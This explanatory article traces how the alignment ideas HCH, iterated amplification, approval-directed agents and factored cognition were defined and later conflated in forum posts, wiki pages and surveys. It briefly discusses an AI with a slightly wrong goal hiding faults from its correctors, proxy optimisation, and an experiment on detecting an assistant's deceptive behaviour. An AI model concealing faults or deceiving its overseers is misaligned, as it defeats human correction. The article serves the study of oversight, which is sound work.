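# How HCH, iterated amplification, approval-directed agents and factored cognition came to be confused

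## What each term meant in the texts that introduced it

Approval-directed agents, HCH, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) and factored cognition are related ideas in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as the people using them intend. Paul Christiano introduced the first three, and the research non-profit Ought developed the fourth. The ideas appeared between 2014 and 2018, mostly in blog posts, and the later ones borrowed parts of the earlier ones, so readers have often taken them for a single proposal. An approval-directed agent is a design for choosing actions, HCH is an imaginary process that nobody could carry out in full, IDA is a training scheme, and factored cognition is a way of dividing up work.

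Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he was working at the Alignment Research Center and sat on Ought's board. All four ideas address the problem of where a machine learning system gets its training signal, the examples or scores it learns from. *Supervising strong learners* (2018), the paper that first tried IDA on trained models, sorts tasks by who or what can supply that signal. An algorithm can score a game, and a person can label images or judge whether a car is driving well, but nobody can reliably grade a transit system design or a long-term prediction. A system that copies people stays at their level, and one rewarded for looking good to people is only as good as their judgment. Christiano's response was to strengthen the human supervisor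 with AI assistants.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano described the approval-directed agent in December 2014, using a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is the overseer, a word that later covered any person or system supplying the examples or ratings used in training.

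A goal-directed agent picks actions for their effect on some outcome, so a goal-directed chess program plays whatever wins. Arthur, who is approval-directed, plays the move that Hugh would rate most highly. If Hugh cannot see the point of a brilliant sacrifice, Arthur does not make it. Christiano openly accepted that the decisions would be no better than the weaker of the two could make. In return, he hoped the approach would tolerate mistakes. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur behaves sloppily and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the fault from the people who might correct it.

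The design depends on how Hugh gives his ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh needs a scale on which a collapse lowers the rating far more than a detour does.

This definition doesn't include copies of Hugh or require anyone to split a task into parts. It leaves "considered at length" undefined. *Abstract approval-direction*, a post by Christiano on the explanatory website Arbital, states the design more formally. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection". Writing V down requires formal accounts of the operator and of reflection, and HCH was Christiano's candidate for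 the account of reflection.

### HCH, weak and strong

Christiano posted the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016 and reposted it on the forum LessWrong in November 2018, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In the definition, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and Christiano credited the idea of a recursive acronym to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He offered HCH as the best way he then had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and said that it had plenty of problems.

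Readers of the repost asked how the regress ends. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, it never does, because every copy hands the question to another copy and none works on it. A commenter called Vaniver described a strategy that does terminate. Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that three lemmas would settle it, so he asks the machine about each lemma separately. A copy that receives a lemma may need to ask about smaller lemmas. Eventually some copy gets a statement it can prove outright, and each copy returns its proof to the copy that asked. Christiano conceded that when the questions do not shrink in this way, the definition does not pick out one process, even for a fixed human. A class of solutions then fits it, and some could be bad. Another commenter, cousin_it, imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano thought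 that anyone relying on HCH would have to rule such solutions out.

The definition leaves open who the human is and how long each copy may think. Cousin_it asked Christiano for the hardest problem that could be solved by a version limited to ten levels, ten questions per person and one day each. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that the answer was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could use pointers. He added that most people were less optimistic.

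"HCH" on its own can mean either of two versions, depending on the date and the writer. In the January 2016 version, which later writers call weak HCH, a person asks a copy a question and gets an answer, with no further exchange. In the later version, strong HCH, the person can hold a dialogue with a helper and return to the same one afterwards. The messages can also contain pointers, which are references to other agents that the recipient can then question. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2 October 2016) describes a system of this kind. Every new agent gets an ID, and agents can build a data structure out of other agents and pass along only a pointer to its root, so a short message can stand for an arbitrarily large one.

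### Versions of HCH that a program could realise

*Humans Consulting HCH* also defines variants that replace the perfect imitation with a real algorithm. In HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P guesses the answer a person would give if they could consult HCHᴾ. Max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which learns by trying outputs and favouring those that score well. A looks for the output that a person would rate most highly if they could consult max-HCHᴬ. A third variant uses a prediction market instead of an algorithm. These definitions are still circular, like that of HCH, but Hugh now consults a fallible program or market.

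Christiano warns in his post that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. The phrases look almost the same but differ in what P has to predict.

To predict HCH, P has to work out from the definition of the ideal what the endless process would output. Nobody can run HCH, so P has no correct answers to learn from and has to reason about something it has never observed. A very good predictor might do this well. With HCHᴾ, P predicts a person who can consult a working copy of P. Researchers can give a real person that copy, record what they say and train P on the record. But the person's helpers are no better than P, so P's mistakes get into the answers it is learning to predict. In Christiano's summary, HCHᴾ will generally predict worse but is easier to implement.

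In a comment under the post, another reader, Rafael Harth, wrote the definition out as a sequence. P first learns to predict the human, and each later stage learns from the one before it. Each stage needs a separate training process, so HCHᴾ, the limit of the sequence, would need infinitely many training processes.

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* preserves another wording of the post, in which "totally different" describes another contrast, between max-HCHᴬ and A's output when it maximises the score that HCH would assign. Christiano called the latter "essentially abstract approval-direction" and thought it much more likely to produce good actions. But it can't be trained conventionally, because nobody can tell the learner what score HCH would give. An agent whose overseer is HCH therefore combines approval-direction and HCH, though each also makes sense without the other.

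No realisable variant can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its algorithm's abilities but HCHᴾ probably could not. He left open whether any of the variants would keep reflecting the human's judgment, because a more guarded human makes the system more faithful but less capable.

### Amplification

Amplification is one step of improvement, which Christiano defines in *Capability amplification* as transforming a policy (a rule for choosing an agent's actions from its observations) into a better one, typically by applying the weak policy many times and using more computation. He had earlier called it "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification" but dropped both terms as too broad.

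Christiano's example is a question-answering system A that cannot tell whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person has twenty seconds to do better. The person asks A how to quantify solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano writes A⁺ for the person and A working together. A⁺ has answered a question that A could not, but A on its own would still fail on the same question. A⁺ is also much slower. In his general version of the problem, A takes one second per episode and the people building A⁺ get a day.

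An appendix to the post describes what happens when amplification is repeated without training in between. The starting point is the trivial policy ∅, which always does nothing. ∅⁺ is the human working with ordinary tools, and ∅⁺⁺ is the human with access to ∅⁺, so a human who can consult humans. Each further plus sign adds a layer of people. Every layer reduces to calls on the human H, so the whole process can be written as a computation that uses only H. Under what Christiano calls simple ergodicity assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point Ω, which he describes as "very similar to HCH". HCH is therefore roughly the result of infinitely many amplification steps, though a person can carry out a single step now.

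The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. There may also be abilities that cannot be reached with any number of steps. Christiano calls such a barrier an obstruction: a division of all policies into a lower and an upper set, such that nobody can amplify a member of the lower set into something as good as any member of the upper one. His example of a hard case is writing a very good textbook on general relativity using people who each work for one day and have never learned calculus. It may be that none of them could learn the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across a great many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that convey the theory correctly. Christiano did not claim to know how they could do this.

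### Distillation and IDA

Distillation reduces the computation required by training a fast agent to do what a slower, stronger expert does. In a 2018 guest post, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra described Christiano's scheme for combining distillation with amplification and called it IDA. *Supervising strong learners* uses the name Iterated Amplification for the method.

Cotra begins with a trade-off between broad and narrow training methods. Broad methods reward a system for the eventual consequences of its actions. The system can then discover strategies that no human knows, but it is pursuing a proxy for what people want, and optimizing even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous. Narrow methods train the system to mimic an expert, or score each small choice by how reasonable it looks. They keep the system's behaviour close to human behaviour, and therefore its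 ability close to human ability. IDA uses narrow methods in every round and relies on amplification to increase the system's ability.

Her model for IDA is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure amplifies the network by running it many times to look ahead and find better ones. Training then distils the search into the network by teaching it to predict the search's choice directly, and the next search starts from the improved network. In IDA, a person does the amplification by deciding what to delegate and how to combine the results, so that step does not need a fixed algorithm.

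The scheme fits on one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the human, and A[n] is the model after *n* rounds of training. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the composite of the human, many copies of A[n] and aids such as external memory. *Supervising strong learners* calls the agent X and writes the same composite as Amplify^H(X). Distil trains a faster model, A[n+1], to reproduce what the composite does. In Cotra's example, the task is to be a personal assistant. H asks one copy of the current model to find a meeting time, another to order lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, then combines the results. The next model learns to do all of this itself.

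H stays the same throughout. This confused some readers because Cotra also writes that the composite takes over H's role as overseer. One commenter proposed overwriting H with the composite after each round. Another answered that H is an ordinary human every time, only with a better helper. Cotra also describes two ways to start the process. In her personal assistant example, H first trains A[0] by imitation, while in her pseudocode A[0] is a random model. The difference matters little, because H can ignore a useless helper, and the first round then amounts to distilling the human alone.

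Cotra calls IDA a template with slots for two procedures, amplification and distillation. Distil can mean training the new model to imitate the composite or training it on the composite's ratings, and the formula does not specify which. (Debate and recursive reward modelling, two neighbouring proposals, use humans with AI help as judges.) She lists three conditions that seem necessary: distillation must preserve alignment, amplification must preserve alignment, and at least some human experts must be able to keep amplifying themselves to arbitrarily high ability at the task. She notes that Ought was gathering evidence on the second and third.

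### Factored cognition

Ought presented its project under the name "factored cognition" in May 2018. *Factored Cognition* introduces the project with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer, then supposes that during those 15 minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that you get its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. If each copy can delegate to 100 more copies, the group has 10,101 members, including you, who together work about 2,500 hours while you experience 15 minutes.

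Ought defines factored cognition as mechanisms that break sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", done by contributors who don't know the big picture. The term also refers to the hypothesis that any task can be split repeatedly until every piece is small enough for a person to do. A group can use factored cognition on a particular problem whether or not the hypothesis is true.

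Ought was interested in the practice because it wanted to train machine learning systems on deliberation, but thinking produces little data to train on. The only concrete approach it knew was to have people deliberate through explicit actions in narrow contexts, record those actions, train a model to imitate them and apply the model repeatedly. It described this as a central component of IDA. But people deliberate first in this plan, so researchers can study how well they do before any model exists.

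By September 2022 Ought was applying the term "factored cognition" to software. Its primer is a tutorial on programs that make many calls to a language model. The primer's chapter *Factored Cognition* keeps the 2018 definition almost word for word and calls programs that describe how to break down a task "recipes". It treats factored cognition as a prerequisite for supervising a system's reasoning step by step, rather than training the system end to end on final results.

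### Eight numbers

Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time, and the task is to add the eight numbers 5, 2, 7, 1, 3, 8, 6 and 4.

In HCH, the first person splits the list in half and asks the machine for the total of each half. Two copies of the person receive four numbers each, split them into pairs and ask for the total of each pair. Four more copies add the pairs, getting 7, 8, 11 and 10. The two copies above them add those results to get 15 and 21, and the first person adds 15 and 21 to get 36, so each of the seven people does one addition. Weak HCH is enough here because eight numbers fit on a slip of paper. If the list were too long for anyone to read, the first person would need the pointers of strong HCH to refer to each half without looking at it.

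IDA reaches the same total through three rounds of training, starting with an untrained A[0]. In the first round, the human ignores A[0] and adds many pairs of numbers, and distillation produces A[1], which can add two numbers. In the second round, the human takes lists of four, sends each half to a copy of A[1] and adds the two results. A[2] is trained on these totals to add four numbers directly. The third round does the same with lists of eight and copies of A[2], producing A[3]. Given the eight numbers, A[3] outputs 36 by itself, and no tree of people exists at that point. The training also doesn't require A[3] to add in pairs internally.

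Factored cognition can be tested without training anything. Seven people in a room, using slips of paper, can follow the same plan as the copies in HCH. If they get 36, the organisers have learned that this task splits well into parts.

To add several numbers, an approval-directed agent considers possible totals, estimates how highly the overseer would rate each, and proposes the one with the highest estimate. An overseer who can only add two numbers cannot tell whether 36 or 37 is the correct total. With assistance, such as six helpers, a copy of A[2] or a pocket calculator, the overseer can rate 36 at 1 and every other total at 0. The agent may use any method to find its proposal.

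The example also shows why distillation is useful. After *n* rounds, the last agent stands in for a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is one person after the first round, three after the second and seven after the third. A tree with 99 levels of helpers below the first person has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 people, about 10³⁰, which is more than anyone could ever assemble. If the first agent already imitates one person and distillation is perfect, about 99 rounds of IDA would approximate that tree. Even if imperfect distillation required a hundred times as many rounds, the total would be only about 9,900.

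A constant penalty is an optimistic assumption for sums. If each newly trained agent introduces an error into one answer in a hundred, nobody checks the answers, and one wrong part makes the total wrong, then A[1] is right 99 per cent of the time, A[3] about 93 per cent, and A[7], which adds 128 numbers, about 28 per cent. For a large tree to be reliable, the people and agents in it would have to catch each other's errors.

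### Five questions for any text or experiment

Descriptions of all four ideas use the same words, so vocabulary is a poor guide to which idea a text or experiment concerns. Five questions distinguish them more reliably, and the table gives the answers that follow from the definitions. In the salt and sugar example, a person actually carries out the procedure and splits the question into parts, but nobody trains a model, so there is no training signal and no cycle to repeat. The example is therefore a single amplification and a small case of factored cognition.

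| Question | HCH | IDA | Factored cognition | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an ideal, or does someone run it? | An ideal | Someone runs it | Someone runs it, with people or programs | A design that someone could run; an ideal when HCH is the overseer |
| Does anyone decompose the task? | Yes, wherever a copy asks for help with a part | Usually, during amplification | Always | Not necessarily |
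| Does anyone train a model on the result? | No | Yes, in every round | Not necessarily | Not on a decomposition; the agent may learn to predict ratings |
| Is the training signal imitation or reward? | Neither (imitation in HCHᴾ, reward in max-HCHᴬ) | Either, or both | Neither, unless someone trains on the records | The overseer's ratings |
| Does the cycle of training repeat? | No; the process calls itself | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

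## How summaries, reference pages and surveys used the terms

Most readers have met these ideas secondhand, in an introductory post, a wiki entry or a paragraph of a survey. Such explanations have to leave things out, which does no harm if readers can still work out what would count as evidence for or against the idea. An explanation conflates the ideas when it would lead readers to use the wrong evidence, for example by judging a training scheme from an experiment that involved no training.

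### Two descriptions from 2018

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* appeared on 22 October 2018, after LessWrong readers had been discussing Christiano's scheme for months. It reported experiments only in simple toy domains. It presented iterated amplification as a way to specify goals too large for a person to handle directly. Instead of labelling examples or writing a reward function, people show the system how to split a task into easier pieces. This description led with decomposition, although the scheme also trains a model in every round. Many later definitions read like shortened versions of OpenAI's.

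Cotra's post, which appeared on LessWrong five weeks later, gives equal weight to both halves of the scheme. In her account, IDA repeatedly uses a trained model "as a subroutine in a more powerful decision-making process" and retrains it on the better decisions that result. The human in her personal assistant example splits up the work, but her definition of amplification only requires the human to improve on their own performance by calling the AI many times. She doesn't mention HCH, factored cognition or approval-directed agents.

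One of Cotra's conditions for success is easy to mistake for Ought's factored cognition hypothesis. She requires that some experts could eventually solve any problem by delegating to assistants about as intelligent as themselves. But she gives those experts unlimited memory and time, while Ought's hypothesis requires every piece of the work to be small. If people with 15 minutes each failed at a task, that would count against Ought's hypothesis but not against Cotra's condition.

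Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* later surveyed the available explanations. Nguyen thought none of them was both accessible and complete. Nguyen found Cotra's post easy to understand but limited in scope, and Christiano's own posts quite difficult. Alex Zhu's FAQ clarified important points but did not place them in the wider agenda.

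### The reference pages

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment researchers, have short reference pages on three of the four ideas. Ben Pace wrote the entry on HCH, which describes "a setup where humans can consult simulations of themselves to help answer questions". Pace distinguishes HCH from iterated amplification by presenting it as a concept that people use when discussing that proposal. He then quotes Christiano's original definition, which describes weak HCH, and doesn't mention that a strong version exists. The word "setup" also makes HCH sound like something engineers could build. One reader, Yoav Ravid, complained in the entry's discussion that the description seemed to stop halfway and left him asking "Why is this useful?"

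The entry on factored cognition, by Ruben Bloom and others, repeats Ought's phrase about "many small and mostly independent tasks" but calls the idea an approach to artificial intelligence, whereas Ought's definition also covers people working without any AI. The entry describes factored cognition as "related to" iterated amplification without explaining how. In Bloom's version of April 2020, this sentence gave the full name, "Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)". That July another editor cut "Distillation and" but kept the abbreviation, so the D no longer stands for anything. The edit was harmless in itself, because Christiano's paper also uses the shorter name, but it removed the page's only mention of training.

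LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* mentions neither HCH nor decomposition. It describes "recursively using each new AI to build a slightly smarter and still aligned AI" and refers readers to factored cognition for further reading. This keeps the terms apart but omits the human and both steps, so an AI that wrote the code for its successor would fit the definition. The words "still aligned" also make success part of the definition, whereas Cotra listed whether alignment is preserved among the things researchers had yet to establish.

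Users of the site have often filed a single post under several of these headings. Harth's guide to iterated amplification and debate appears under iterated amplification and factored cognition. "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment" appears under factored cognition and HCH, and "HCH and Adversarial Questions" appears under HCH and iterated amplification. An introductory text on task decomposition for scalable oversight is filed under HCH. Filing a post under a heading only means that someone thought it relevant, but anyone who learns the subject by browsing will find that the three headings list much the same posts.

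The page *Iterated amplification* on Issa Rice's personal wiki lists HCH, amplification, distillation, factored cognition and approval-directed agents as separate terms, and Rice warns that they are not necessarily about IDA. But he defines IDA as the technical alignment agenda that Christiano works on, and Nguyen's title uses the name in the same way. HCH and approval-directed agents belong to IDA in that sense, because Christiano worked on them, but not if "IDA" means the training loop.

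At least one writer conflated the two meanings. A forum post that ranked alignment approaches by their risk of failure first described IDA as a repeated cycle in which an AI interacts with humans, and engineers build a new AI with the abilities of the pair. It then called IDA a family of methods that "includes debate, HCH, and others". The post argued that humans might fail to steer the AI during amplification, and that the next AI might then fail to learn what people care about. This argument cannot apply to HCH, which has no next AI and no learning, but the post's ranking appears to cover HCH.

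### Rice's question and Shah's answer

In 2019 Rice asked on LessWrong how the recursive approaches to alignment differed. He listed eight: ALBA, HCH in its weak and strong versions, iterated amplification, debate, meta-execution, recursive reward modelling, factored cognition and factored evaluation. ALBA was an earlier scheme by Christiano that Rice suspected iterated amplification had replaced. Meta-execution is a way of handling questions too large for any single agent to read, and factored evaluation applies decomposition to judging someone else's work.

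Rice hoped to find one template with a few settings, so that each approach would be one choice of those settings. He proposed nine settings, including how capable the agents are, what they may communicate, who splits the questions, who gives feedback and how deep the recursion goes. He had already noticed that HCH did not fit well, because it was not strictly an approach to alignment and he could find no training method to enter for it.

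Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that Rice seemed to be treating every item as something people could implement. Shah replaced the nine settings with two properties: what it would take to implement the idea, and what the system learns. Some ideas are theoretical and need infinite computation. People alone can carry out others, though very inefficiently, and the rest need machine learning, with the hope that the result will be efficient enough to compete with unaligned systems. As for what the system learns, a task-based agent learns to perform a task or to reason in a certain way, while a reward-based one learns to provide a good reward signal for another system. Shah thought task-based systems were more elegant when everything works, but expected reward-based ones to cope better when training is difficult.

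| Item | How Shah described it | What it takes | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH | An ideal in which each human can delegate to other agents | Theoretical | Task-based |
| Strong HCH | The same ideal with dialogue, and with pointers to other agents | Theoretical | Task-based |
| Factored cognition | The hypothesis that strong HCH can solve arbitrary tasks; in practice, strong HCH or meta-execution with limited computation | People alone | Task-based |
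| Factored evaluation | The hypothesis that strong HCH can supply a reward signal for arbitrary tasks; in practice, the same limited process producing rewards | People alone | Reward-based |
| Iterated amplification | Training an agent to behave like HCH of limited depth, and increasing the depth over time | Machine learning | Task-based |
| Recursive reward modelling | The same, on tasks that help to evaluate the task of interest | Machine learning | Reward-based |
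| Meta-execution | A component of other approaches | Not classified | Not classified |
| Debate | Not really recursive, but reliant on breaking thought into trees of arguments and counterarguments | Not classified | Not classified |

Shah left out ALBA for the reason Rice had given. He would use the phrase "approaches to alignment" only for ideas that need machine learning. Among the items he classified, those were iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. He added that debate was unlikely to work if the factored cognition hypothesis was false.

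Rice then objected to the classification, saying that IDA could be task-based or reward-based, depending on how distillation works. Shah answered that he had meant only the version that uses imitation, which he considered the canonical example. His entry for IDA is therefore narrower than Cotra's template.

Rice also asked how IDA could approximate HCH, given that the agents in HCH are ordinary humans and the agents in IDA eventually become superhuman. Shah explained that "agent" could mean either the human-level base agent that both schemes start with or the powerful agent, which is the system as a whole. In HCH the powerful agent is the entire tree. In IDA it is either the trained network or the network's copies together with the person using them. Only the powerful agent becomes superhuman, and in IDA its abilities approach those of the whole HCH tree in the limit.

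Shah's account of weak HCH changed during the exchange. He first wrote that its recursion was linear, with each person consulting one copy and no branching. Rice could see how a chain might compute a factorial, but not how it would answer "Should I get laser eye surgery?", which splits into several questions. Rice also pointed out that Vaniver's example with three lemmas branched, as did Zhu's infinite tree. Shah initially suggested that the commenters must have meant strong HCH, because "HCH" almost always referred to that version. After rereading the sources, he withdrew the claim and edited his answer. Both versions branch, but they differ in how people may communicate.

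Shah was less confident in his definition of factored evaluation because nobody had yet explained the idea in detail. He had called meta-execution a component, but Rice quoted Christiano describing it as a combination that already included strong HCH. Shah partly conceded the point, and told another reader who asked about it that he wasn't sure.

Even a specialist who was trying to separate the terms misremembered one of them in the thread. But none of the corrections changes Shah's division into ideals, work that people can do alone, and schemes that need machine learning. Neither Rice's list nor Shah's answer includes approval-directed agents.

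### Two overviews that separate HCH from training

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) made the relation between HCH and IDA more exact. He wrote Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). If training succeeded perfectly, M would give the same answers as a human consulting M, and further rounds would change nothing. Hubinger identified this fixed point with HCH. He noted in a footnote that reaching it would require infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

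He used the separation to decide which questions belong to which idea. *Outer alignment* is the question of whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective. For imitative amplification, that depends on whether HCH is aligned. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would be good enough to use, which also depends on HCH. If hard problems needed flashes of insight that a tree of humans could not reproduce, the system would not be good enough, however well the training went. *Inner alignment* is whether training produces a model that does pursue its objective, and *training competitiveness* is whether a leading developer could use the process without losing its lead. Both of these depend on the training rather than on HCH.

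Hubinger also treated approval-based amplification, which trains the model on the amplified overseer's approval, as a separate proposal. A commenter under Cotra's post had asked for different names for the imitation and reward versions of IDA, because he thought the imitation version was safe and the reward version unsafe. Hubinger's terms give the two versions different names. Hubinger cautioned that he had selected his versions for analysis and that the approaches' inventors might not endorse them.

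In 2021, Adam Shimi wrote an essay on the epistemology of HCH alone, because he and many others found the uses of the term confusing. He distinguished three readings of HCH, each with its own standard of evidence.

When HCH is read as a philosophical abstraction, it is an attempt to make "enlightened judgment" precise, and researchers can test it against their intuitions about good judgment. Shimi's example came from an argument by Joe Collman about debate. A judge who wants the best for the world may reward a debater for giving a cure for a disease, even if the question was about something trivial. An altruistic human in HCH might likewise answer a more important question than the one asked. That would be useful, but few people would call it an enlightened judgment about the original question.

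Read as an intermediary alignment scheme, HCH is a target that would arguably be aligned if anyone could build it, and the open problems are how to approximate it and what that would require. Shimi placed Ought's experiments under this reading, as attempts to build a bounded version and see what it can do. He warned against judging them as tests of whether HCH is aligned, since they start from the assumption that it is. Read as a model of computation, HCH is comparable to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The human becomes a formal component, and researchers ask which problems the whole system could solve. Shimi's example was Abram Demski's work comparing HCH with logical induction, a formal account of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics. Demski's analysis contains no human, so it would baffle someone who read it as a claim about human judgment.

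Shimi distinguished HCH from IDA and debate, which he described as concrete schemes aimed at HCH. He used "HCH" for both the weak and strong versions, and said so. His three readings apply to both, so the difference does not affect the essay.

### Surveys and research papers, 2023 to 2026

Surveys usually discuss IDA under scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge. Many then classify it under decomposition. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) does this but still describes both steps of the loop correctly. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) uses iterated amplification as its example of the decomposition type, which it says "constructs training signals iteratively by integrating solutions to simpler subtasks". *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025)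 lists Christiano's 2018 paper under "Task Decomposition". The label is harmless as a heading, because that paper did use decomposition.

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the other well-known survey of 2023, misdescribes the steps. It describes amplification as the human working with several copies of A[0] to create an improved agent, A[1]. In Cotra's notation, the human and those copies together are Amplify(H, A[0]), and distillation then produces A[1]. A reader who follows the survey could not tell where a mistake in training might enter.

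*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) leaves distillation out of its definition of IDA, although the "D" stands for it. It presents IDA as a template in which a human supervisor "decomposes a complex task into easier subtasks" and hands them to weaker AIs. In the example of the eight numbers, a person would send pairs to copies of A[1]. Unless someone trains A[2] on the results, the helpers never improve. The definition therefore covers only one amplification step, or factored cognition with AI workers.

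*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes iterated amplification as relying on "humans' ability to safely decompose a complex task into smaller problems". Unlike the risk review, it says the method constructs strong AIs directly. It then objects that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks. This objection applies to the factored cognition hypothesis, and it affects IDA to the extent that amplification depends on decomposition.

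*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines both iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as methods that decompose hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that humans can supervise. This definition fits recursive reward modelling, in which helpers assist with evaluation, and would also fit a version of iterated amplification that distils from ratings. In the imitation version, however, the person splits the task itself rather than its evaluation, and the next model learns to perform the task. One of the researchers behind recursive reward modelling wrote in a forum reply that, while developing it, his group had understood amplification to be "quite different".

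Some recent papers distinguish the terms more carefully. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) reverses IDA's name to "iterated amplification and distillation", which doesn't change the meaning, and lists it, debate and recursive reward modelling as separate proposals. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) separates IDA from recursive task decomposition. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) is the most exact, because it describes decomposition as something that "underpins" IDA, factored cognition and recursive summarisation, and so as a shared part of three different things. It cites Sandoval and Rushing (2025), not Ought, for factored cognition.

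The word "amplified" is now also used more broadly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "amplified oversight" as a general term and describes plans to concentrate on debate, which has no cycle of amplification and distillation. The 2026 complementarity paper treats the phrase as a synonym for scalable oversight and includes under it AI critics and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with AI feedback based on written principles. Work on amplified oversight may therefore be unrelated to IDA.

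| Account | Terms it uses | What it keeps apart | What it merges | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Iterated amplification | Demonstrated decomposition, labelled data and reward functions | Amplification and decomposition | Shorthand |
| Cotra | IDA | Amplification and distillation | Imitation and reward, both under Distil | Shorthand |
| Entry on HCH | HCH, iterated amplification | The ideal and the proposal | Nothing, but it omits strong HCH | Incomplete |
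| Entry on factored cognition | Factored cognition, IDA | The two terms | Nothing | Incomplete |
| Rice's wiki | All four ideas | All four as terms | IDA and Christiano's whole agenda | Ambiguous |
| Forum ranking of approaches | IDA, HCH, debate | Nothing | All three | Conflation |
| Shah | HCH, IDA, factored cognition and neighbours | Ideals, human work and machine learning | IDA and its imitation version | Shorthand, which he explained |
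| Hubinger | HCH, two kinds of amplification | HCH and training; imitation and approval | Nothing | Clear |
| Shimi | HCH, IDA, factored cognition | HCH and IDA | Weak and strong HCH | Shorthand, which he announced |
| *Large Language Model Alignment* | IDA | Amplification and distillation | Nothing, apart from the heading | Shorthand |
| Ji and colleagues | IDA | IDA and weak-to-strong generalisation | The amplified group and the next model | Conflation |
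| *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* | IDA, debate | IDA and debate | IDA and a single amplification | Conflation |
| *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* | Iterated amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling | All three | Amplification and decomposition | Shorthand, until the objection |
| *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* | Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling | Both of them from debate | The two with each other | Conflation for imitation-based IDA |
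| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | IDA, factored cognition, recursive summarisation | All three | Nothing | Clear |

These differences affect what people believe researchers have tested. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among techniques that nobody has yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The October 2026 version of an encyclopedia article on AI alignment says the same technique was used to train an AI to summarise whole books, which is a realistic task by most standards. The two accounts can conflict only because the name can mean either any training on decomposed tasks or only the repeated loop.

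A negative result can be misattributed in the same way. The 2026 complementarity paper reports an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. Individual pieces of a conversation showed what it was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. On the original definitions, this is evidence about factored cognition for that kind of task. It would count against IDA only if the person doing the amplifying split the conversation up in the same way, and that person could instead give the whole conversation to one helper. But anyone who had learned that IDA is decomposition would count the result against IDA anyway.

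## HCH and the agent that training produces: the confusion and the corrections

Readers who treat HCH and IDA as one idea tend to expect the agent at the end of training to be an HCH, or at least to think like one. In the example of the eight numbers, they would expect seven small adders inside A[3], passing totals up to one another. Alex Zhu described this misreading in 2018 in a text that Christiano checked, so we have better evidence about it than about most of the others.

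### Zhu's FAQ

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) answers questions that had confused Zhu and the people he talked to. Zhu asked Christiano for clarification many times, but his early drafts still contained serious errors, which Christiano asked him to correct. Christiano had no major disagreements with the final version and endorsed it as a reasonable account of his views, though he might have put many small points differently.

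Zhu added the note about this endorsement after Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how far Christiano agreed with the FAQ. Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano's approach would work, and didn't want to spend much effort arguing against a text that Christiano might disown. Zhu didn't list the errors in the drafts, so it is unclear whether any concerned HCH.

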